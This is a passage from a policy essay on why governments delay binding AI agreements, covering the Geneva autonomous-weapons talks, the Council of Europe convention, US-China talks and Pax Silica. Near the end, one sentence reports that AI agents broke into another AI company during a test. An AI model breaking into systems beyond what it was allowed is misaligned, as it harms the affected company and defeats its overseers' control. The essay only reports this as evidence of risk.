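Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the final text agrees with press reports.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
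|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument" in place of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
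| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The final text gives a group of government experts until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

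Russia gave a procedural reason. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, the existing rules on the conduct of war. Some other states also argued that this law is enough.

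*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Both countries had joined the October call for a firm mandate, so their support seems to have weakened once they faced a text that might restrict them. They may also have wanted a text Russia would accept.

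The states that wanted a treaty made concessions in the final hours because, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. In the seabed mining case, developing countries also made large concessions to holdouts, but most of the industrial states then joined. In Geneva, Russia and the United States got a weaker text and promised only further talks in return, in which each keeps its veto.

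The majority could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the current forum. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions left the same forum and concluded their own treaty in 2008, but Russia, China and the United States never joined it. A separate treaty would be stricter and quicker to conclude, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

### The Council of Europe's convention

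One binding treaty deals with AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It requires parties to make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but they can largely choose how. The Convention exempts national security and sets no limit on how capable a system may be.

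The United States, Britain, Israel, the European Union and six smaller European states signed the convention on the day it opened. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

Such a delay is normal for the kinds of arms control and investment treaties discussed earlier. The European Union already has its own AI law, so ratification would change little there and can wait. The US administration that signed left office four months later. The Trump administration has rejected international regulation, so US ratification seems unlikely while Trump is president.

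China and India took no part in drafting the convention, so they can join only after it takes effect and only if existing parties unanimously agree to invite them. Their absence therefore doesn't show that they have chosen to delay.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would be reported and what the warnings would contain.

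In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, reported that less than a week later the incident channel was still not working and warnings depended on direct contact between senior officials.

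Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke about AI more broadly, calling for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

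The leaders did issue a written declaration that day, together with President Putin, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but has much weaker backing. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds counts as "involved", and nobody has defined a "major" action.

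France's promise in 1968 to behave like an NPT member was also informal, but its delegate made it before the General Assembly, where other governments could hold France to it. The Shenzhen understanding rests mainly on one American minister's account of a private conversation, which he was presenting as an achievement of the trip. It may still matter, because an informal understanding can make it easier to put off a formal one. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, says that American delegates in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control while hesitating to accept a binding treaty.

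### Does either government want to slow down?

The United States has mostly said no to AI agreements. Trump has declared that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. In September, while agreeing to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen he was more open to regulation. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

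In the CNBC interview, Bessent gave a security reason for keeping the pace, saying that attacks using AI came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He treated the military understanding as separate, since it had "nothing to do with competition". A government that believes its lead protects it would see a pause as giving up that protection as well as the economic gains, which is a much greater sacrifice than giving up a profitable industry alone.

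Some American politicians want to restrict AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress must urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party gained ground in that month's elections, but the president negotiates treaties, and ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

China's leaders talk more about control than about speed. Xi says AI must always remain under human control, which does not commit China to any particular pace. Beijing has objected publicly to American limits on its access to chips, and in July 2025 it proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, which would give China a role in writing the rules. China does not offer in any of these statements to slow down in return for an American pause.

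China may also have less room to slow down than the United States. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's view that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". A government that is behind has reason to fear that a limit agreed now would lock in its lower position, much as the NPT's 1967 cutoff did to India. It could also gain, since a pause would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. It is hard to tell from public statements which consideration matters more to Beijing.

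### Rewards for joining, and rewards for something else

Trade restrictions can penalize states that delay joining a treaty, as when members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. President Macron has proposed something similar for AI. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, he told a summit in Barbados in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles.

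Such a condition would probably work on companies before states. Suppose accepting the principles would cost a company 10 a year in slower releases, and the French market is worth 2 a year to it. The company would refuse if only France applied the condition. If enough governments applied it to put more than 10 a year at risk, the company would accept, and it would permanently lose sales for each year it held out. The number of governments taking part therefore matters more than how strongly any one of them is committed.

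For now this is only a proposal, and 18 leaders' signatures don't show that 18 governments would close their markets. The best AI services come from American companies, so governments that shut them out would hurt their own firms, and Washington might retaliate. The restrictions in the Montreal Protocol were easier to apply because they covered a few chemicals for which the industry was already developing substitutes. A company's acceptance also wouldn't commit its government, though it might give the company less reason to lobby against a treaty.

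The United States offers its partners a different reward through Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. It launched the group in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. In mid-November 2026 those countries signed a declaration in San Francisco with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

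VOA's report on the Pax Silica declaration mentions no requirement that members limit their own AI. Members gain a closer place in the American supply network by aligning with Washington, regardless of what they build. China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings, while the State Department said at the launch that the group was not meant to isolate any one country.

Pax Silica may weaken a later restraint agreement. The MIRI draft relies on refusing chips to countries that stay out, which would matter less to a government that already expects reliable supplies through Pax Silica. Pax Silica could also help, because its members already cooperate against smuggling, and any agreement that counts chips would need that cooperation. But neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, both essential to chipmaking, was among the ten signatories in San Francisco.

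American chip controls on China are limited as an incentive in the same way. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The controls impose a real loss on China, but Washington has not offered to lift them if China accepts limits on AI. China would bear the loss whether or not it joined an agreement, so the controls give it no reason to join sooner.

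### The Bridgetown call and India

Macron was speaking at a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown and that closed on 23 November 2026. At the summit, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, and governments missed a similar deadline he had set for autonomous weapons.

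The Bridgetown proposal is too recent for governments to have put it off, but the summit shows what smaller states want from an AI agreement. Participants called for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies fund shared regional pools of AI chips, so that poorer countries have a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

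The request for chips resembles the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation, and access to chips could become an inducement in a later agreement. But these states have little power to hold out for it. Guterres said that two countries and a few companies hold the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, and those two countries could reach an agreement without most of the governments represented in Bridgetown.

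India has more leverage than those states and has kept its options open. It has signed general declarations such as the one in Paris, which required no concessions from it. It has argued that a binding instrument on autonomous weapons would be premature, and in December 2023 it was one of four states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on them. It said then that the discussion belonged in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where it has a veto.

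By joining Pax Silica, India became one of America's technology partners without accepting limits on its own AI. The 2008 exemption similarly gave it access to nuclear trade while it kept its bombs. India's position on AI is less deliberate than its long refusal of the NPT, since nobody has yet offered it an AI treaty. But it has good reason to expect that its size and its usefulness against China will bring it benefits whether or not it accepts restraint.

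### Which of the stated reasons are the real ones?

A government may delay to learn, to keep a programme or to bargain, or because of obstacles at home. The table sorts the main reasons governments and their delegates have given.

| Stated reason | Who gave it | Motive it suggests | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country must stay ahead of its rivals | United States; the Dutch minister, about governments generally | Keeping a programme | Doesn't explain refusing texts that limit nothing |
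| Regulation would destroy economic value | United States | Keeping a programme | Companies that would lose money also lobby the government |
| Existing law is enough | Some states in Geneva | None, if sincere | Also suits states that are developing the weapons |
| More years of talks are needed | United States | Waiting to learn | No particular question to answer |
| No instructions to negotiate | Russia | Obstacles at home | Moscow itself decides what instructions to send |
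| Texts lack practical clarity | Britain, on the Paris declaration | Bargaining | Britain also resisted binding rules in Geneva |

The most believable motive seems to be the wish to keep a weapons programme. American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, weeks before American diplomats asked for five more years of discussion. A state that wanted those years to learn whether the weapons were safe would be more likely to hold off on deploying them.

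Russia's explanation is the least convincing. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and knew the date of the conference, so Moscow had plenty of time to send instructions. Diplomats involved in the talks told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the negotiations, while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. Most of those diplomats wanted a treaty, which may have biased their account, but Russia's objections to the agenda and then to the word "negotiate" support it.

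The claim that existing law is enough, if sincere, is a reason to see no need for a treaty at all, rather than a reason to delay joining one. Switzerland, by contrast, said in 1969 what it was waiting for, and it joined once enough other states had. None of the reasons in the table includes an event that would lead the government to sign.

Hardly any government says that it is waiting for evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. Some evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". That month the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which suits this kind of danger, but neither offered to limit what its developers could build. They may have thought the incident too small to justify limits, or they may not have been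 waiting for evidence.

Support for a treaty can be insincere too. According to Antena 3, the Guardian counted China and Iran among the states in Geneva that were willing to accept a new protocol. Russia was certain to block one, so they could say this without having to accept any limits, much as Pakistan could when it offered in 1979 to join the NPT if India did. China has also proposed defining the weapons to be banned so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. It has joined several nuclear agreements that did not limit its own arsenal, so it might well accept such a protocol, but that would be little evidence of whether it would limit its most capable models.
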